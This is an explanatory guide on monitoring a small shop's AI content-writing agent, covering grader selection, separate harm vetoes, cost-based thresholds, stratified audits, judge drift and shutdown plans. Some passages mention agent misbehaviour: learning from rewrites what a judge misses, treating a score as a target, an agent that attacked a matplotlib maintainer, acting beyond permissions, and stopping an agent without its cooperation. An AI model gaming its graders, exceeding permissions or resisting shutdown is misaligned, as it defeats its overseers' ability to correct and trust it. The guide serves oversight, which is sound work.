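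Later evidence suggests that much apparent drift is noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. A change in one person's score had to reach 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to clearly exceed measurement error. The average score rose by only 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. These results are better evidence that single ratings are unreliable than that the researchers' standards moved in one direction.

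Zhang and colleagues also tuned an idea-selection system to the first round of ratings. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea. This correction is uncertain because it depends on one idea per person, but the shop can use the same method with more repeated posts. If the owner's average score rises by 0.5 for new posts and by 0.4 for ten repeated posts, most of the improvement probably comes from her mood.

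### Choosing a grader for each statement

Anthropic advises using rules where possible, LLM judges where necessary and people sparingly. The shop should try the cheapest grader first, measure its catch rate and false alarm rate on the labelled posts, and move to a more expensive one only if those rates aren't good enough.

| Statement | Cheapest grader likely to be adequate |
|---|---|
| The price matches the catalogue | Rule |
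| The post goes to an approved account | Rule applied to the tool call |
| The post doesn't hurry the reader | LLM judge with labelled examples |
| The shop holds a certificate for any safety claim | Document search, then an LLM judge |
| The post never suggests or implies using a stove indoors | Keyword rule to select stove posts, then a person |
| The post suits the week's news | LLM judge with a news search, then a person if anything turns up |

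Rules that are too literal can reject correct answers. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a rule that required "96.124991…" rejected "96.12". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Similarly, a rule that checks posts against a shop's catalogue could reject every post that gives a price as "£45" if the catalogue lists "45.00".

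A larger set of checks can catch fewer faults than a smaller one. Shankar and colleagues tested two ways of building checks for AI-written product descriptions, about half of which were bad. Four checks built from criteria that people had chosen caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. The researchers had labelled the descriptions and chosen the criteria themselves, which may have helped the smaller set. On a second task, the two methods did equally well.

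An LLM judge should assess one statement per call, to limit the halo effect, and should be able to answer "unknown", an option Anthropic suggests to discourage invented answers. If the answer is "unknown", the gate can let the post through and leave a brand statement to the audit, but it should hold the post for a harm statement.

Splitting the work also makes faults easier to trace. Lindgren's first rewriting agent had to fix tone, abbreviations and sentence structure all at once, and it followed about half of its instructions. He divided the work among four agents so he could test each part separately.

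### Three verdicts instead of one score

The gate should judge brand fit, goal alignment and harm separately, because averaging the scores can let a harmful post through. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5, a 5 for harm means the post is safe, and posts need an average of 3.5 to pass. A post that scores 5 for brand fit, 5 for goal alignment and 1 for harm would pass with an average of about 3.67.

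| Post | Brand | Goal | Harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming, but calls a cycling helmet safe for climbing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Dull and accurate | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.7 |

Both posts pass with the same average, though one could get a climber killed. Doubling the weight on harm lowers the helmet post's average to 3.0, so it fails, but if the judge is slightly more lenient and scores its harm at 2, the average is 3.5 and the post passes again. High scores on the other criteria should not offset a dangerous claim, so a failure on harm has to block publication.

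Comprend's agent has a partial version of such a veto. If the agent can quote six or more violations from a text, the text can't score above 3.7, which is below the pass mark of 4.0. But the cap depends on the number of violations, regardless of how serious they are, so one dangerous sentence wouldn't trigger it.

If a post must pass every check, the graders' false alarms add up and more acceptable posts are rejected. Separate verdicts reduce this problem because each can lead to a different action. The agent can rewrite a post that has the wrong tone. It can send a post meant for existing customers to those customers, as long as it doesn't publish fewer posts for newcomers. A person should read any post that fails on harm.

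The agent should get only one rewrite, since it learns from repeated attempts what the judge misses. Even one rewrite makes the new score hard to interpret. Lindgren reports that a text's score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 after an automatic rewrite, but the same reviewing agent gave both scores, and he includes no independent rating.

### Setting thresholds by cost

One practitioner in Shankar's study wanted a different tolerance for each criterion, because an output may fail some criteria but "must absolutely pass" others. The owner can set these tolerances by comparing the consequences of a false pass (a bad post that gets through) with those of a false alarm.

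Suppose a judge has two settings. The lenient setting catches 70% of bad posts and holds back 10% of good ones, while the strict setting catches 90% and holds back 30%. Each good post held back costs £2 in reading time and delay. The owner estimates that a post with the wrong tone costs £10 and one with a false safety claim costs £2,000.

| Fault | Bad posts a week | Weekly cost, lenient | Weekly cost, strict |
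|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tone | 30 | £284 | £612 |
| False safety claim | 3 | about £2,000 | about £1,200 |

For tone, the lenient setting lets through nine bad posts (£90) and holds back 97 good ones (£194). The strict setting lets through only three bad posts, but its extra false alarms cost far more than the six additional bad posts it stops would have. For safety claims, the strict setting is cheaper even though it wrongly holds back about 300 posts.

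The £2,000 is a guess, so the owner may prefer to start from what it costs to prevent a fault. Each week, the strict setting stops an extra 0.6 false safety claims and costs about £400 more in false alarms, or £665 for each claim stopped. She then only has to decide whether preventing one is worth that much. The equivalent figure for tone is £65. The rarer a fault is, the more each one has to cost to justify the strict setting.

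She can also apply the strict setting to fewer posts. If a rule can identify the 100 posts a week that mention safety, and all three false claims are among them, the strict setting wrongly holds back about 29 posts instead of 300.

### The weekly audit

In an ordinary week the gate passes 882 of the 1,000 posts and flags 118. People read 50 randomly chosen posts from each group, which takes three hours and twenty minutes. They find one bad post among the 50 that passed and nine among the 50 that were flagged.

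Ten bad posts in 100 doesn't mean that 10% of the output is bad, because the auditors read a much larger share of the flagged pile. Each pile has to count according to its size:

882 × 1/50 + 118 × 9/50 = 17.6 + 21.2 ≈ 39 bad posts, or 3.9%

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the general method, which statisticians call stratified sampling. In terms of the number of bad posts, the variance of the estimate is the sum over the piles of

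N² × (1 − n/N) × s²/n

where N is the size of the pile, n is the number of posts people read and s² is the variance of their verdicts, counting a bad post as 1 and a good one as 0. The passed pile contributes about 293 and the flagged pile about 24, so the standard error is √317, or 18 posts.

The usual 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 4 to 74 bad posts. The lower end is impossible because the auditors have already found ten. The formula works poorly when a sample contains only one bad post, and an exact calculation for the passed pile alone gives a range of 1 to 91. A single verdict also changes the estimate considerably, since it would have been 21 if the auditors had found no bad posts in the passed sample and 57 if they had found two.

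Reading only the flagged posts would not solve this. The nine bad posts imply about 21 in the flagged pile, but the sample would look the same whether the gate had let through no bad posts or 200. Choi and colleagues show how little we can conclude from labels without random sampling. From the 100 verdicts alone, we can conclude only that between 10 and 910 of the 1,000 posts are bad.

If the true rates are close to the sample's, reading 73 passed posts and 27 flagged ones, instead of 50 of each, would cut the standard error from 18 to about 16. Choi and colleagues found a much larger penalty for equal samples when estimating a model's accuracy on exam questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal samples and 2.5 with samples in proportion to group size. Their equal samples used many labels on tiny groups. The shop's flagged pile is small too, but it contains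 about half of the bad posts, so reading plenty of it is worthwhile.

*CleanScore* (2026) also recommends choosing the split from pilot data rather than the final results. Otherwise, an auditor who finds something alarming in one pile may keep reading that pile until the total looks worse or better.

The most effective way to narrow the margin of error is to combine audits from several weeks. If the rate stays constant, ten weeks of audits reduce the margin from 35 posts a week to 11. The owner should therefore use the weekly figure to look for sudden changes and the ten-week figure to judge the overall rate.

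The judge can reduce the number of posts people must read only where it predicts their verdicts well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that matching the precision of n human reviews still takes at least n(1 − R²) of them, however many posts the judge grades. R² is the share of the variation in people's verdicts that the judge's scores predict. For the shop's gate, R² is only about 0.1, but with an R² of 0.7 on tone, 30 reviews could match 100. In Kim's example with two equally common types of item, the cheapest design has people read 33 items of the type the judge predicts well and 61 of the other.

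### Re-grading a fixed set of posts

The owner can't tell from the audit whether a change came from the agent or the judge. To find out, she needs a fixed set of labelled posts, perhaps 100 good and 100 bad, which the judge regrades every week and whenever the model or instructions change.

When the judge grades the same posts again, an evaluator can count the verdicts that changed. If 12 verdicts have changed since last week, 11 of them from reject to accept, chance is unlikely to be the cause, and the judge has probably become more lenient. If the changes are split evenly between the two directions, the judge is just inconsistent.

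She should choose the measure and the pass mark in advance. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers set a pass mark of 99% for reproducing a whole ranking, then had a model repeat 100 identical ranking tasks. The model reproduced the whole ranking in 78% of cases, so it clearly failed. But it reproduced the top choice in 95% of cases and kept 98.6% of the pairwise orderings, so someone choosing the measure afterwards could have called it almost perfectly stable.

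A second set tests the agent by having it repeat old assignments in a closed account, including every assignment that led to a serious mistake. Anthropic calls such tests regression tests and expects a pass rate near 100%. Descript built a similar set from real user projects for its video-editing agent. Whenever the model changes, Descript uses it to measure quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours, according to *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026).

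A judge can keep its score on a fixed set of old posts while getting worse at grading new ones. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge drift and created it deliberately by abruptly changing the mix of online shopping conversations partway through the stream its judges were scoring. Software periodically revised the judges' instructions using human scores. Before the change, the revised judge's error in one set-up was 54% lower than that of a judge that kept its original instructions. It was 8% higher just after the change and 32% lower by the end.

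In most of the settings tested, revising the instructions whenever recent errors grew too large worked better than revising them on a schedule. But the software received a human score for every conversation immediately, while the shop gets 100 scores a week. The owner can apply the same idea more slowly by revising the judge when the audit shows a problem, then testing the revision on posts that weren't used to write it. A second LLM can't replace the people in this process, because LLM judges can agree with each other while moving away from human judgement (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

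### Watching the stream and the outcome

Other checks cover all 1,000 posts together. Every week a script should count repeated phrases, compare claims about the same product, check every account and discount against the permitted list, and compare the share of posts aimed at newcomers with the first week's.

Each count needs alarm limits. If the gate normally flags 118 posts a week, chance alone would typically move that number by about ten. An alarm that goes off when the count is below 87 or above 149 would do so by chance only about once in seven years. That assumes the posts are independent, and an agent that writes forty versions of one post will produce larger swings. After a few months, the owner should reset the limits using the shop's own records.

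Documentation from Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, describes a similar routine in which a brand-voice judge repeatedly grades a sample of published text and falling scores trigger alerts. The description shows how the routine can be set up, but it isn't evidence that the alerts catch problems. Scores could also fall because the judge has changed, so the owner should re-grade the fixed set before concluding that the agent's writing has got worse.

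The owner should hide the fixed set, the audit verdicts and the number of second purchases from the agent. She can pass on written corrections, such as "Stop describing stoves as suitable for porches", but a weekly score would give the agent another target.

### When to withdraw posts or stop the agent

The owner should write down how she will respond to problems before any occur, because a busy person who sees good sales will find reasons to wait. The operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer left it running for six days after the attack.

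| Event | Immediate response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| One false claim in a published post | Correct or remove it, and search the log for the same claim | Somebody has checked every match |
| Three or more bad posts among the 50 passed posts in the audit | Hold the affected types of post for approval | A larger audit finds the rate back to normal |
| One dangerous published post | Remove it, warn the people who saw it and hold every post on the subject | The cause is known and the case is in the fixed set |
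| A post to an unapproved account, or any action beyond the agent's permissions | Cancel its logins and its queue | Somebody has read the transcript and narrowed the permissions |
| The gate or the log stops working | Stop publishing | Both work again |

The limit is three bad posts because a weekly sample of 50 will reach it less than once a year when about 1% of passed posts are bad, as in an ordinary week. If the rate rises to 5%, the sample will reach the limit in a little under half of weeks, and at 10% it will do so in about nine weeks out of ten. One clean sample is not enough evidence to resume, since 50 good posts rule out only rates above about 6%.

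The owner must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. If she only asks it to stop, its logins stay active, and scheduling software may still publish posts the agent has already queued. She should hold the passwords herself and rehearse the shutdown once, on a quiet day, to see whether anything is still published.

### What should still need approval

Deleting a post doesn't undo all its effects. For each kind of content, the owner can ask whether she can remove it, whether a correction would reach the people who saw it, and whether she could undo what they did before the correction.

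| Can the shop undo a mistake? | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | A dull joke or a wrong colour in a post on its own account | None, only the gate and the audit |
| At a cost | A wrong price or an overgenerous discount | Only above a fixed limit |
| No | Safety advice, recall notices, accusations, private information, emails to the whole customer list | Every time |

A shop can honour a wrong price or apologise for it, but it can't recall an email from 20,000 inboxes or take back a customer's address after publishing it. Posts about a recent accident and public replies to somebody in distress also belong in the last row. So do changes to the agent's own instructions, graders and spending limits, because they affect every later post.

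Sending in stages can limit how many people an irreversible mistake reaches. If the shop emails 200 customers first and waits a day, a wrong date reaches only 1% of the list, and somebody will probably point it out. This doesn't work for mistakes that readers won't notice, such as a false claim about a helmet.

If 40 posts a week need approval, reading them takes 80 minutes. People who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully, so the shop can occasionally test them by adding a known bad post to the queue and blocking its publication even if someone approves it.

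A long clean record isn't a good reason to remove approval from the last row. Even after 300 faultless stove posts in a row, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be 1%, or about five a year at ten stove posts a week.
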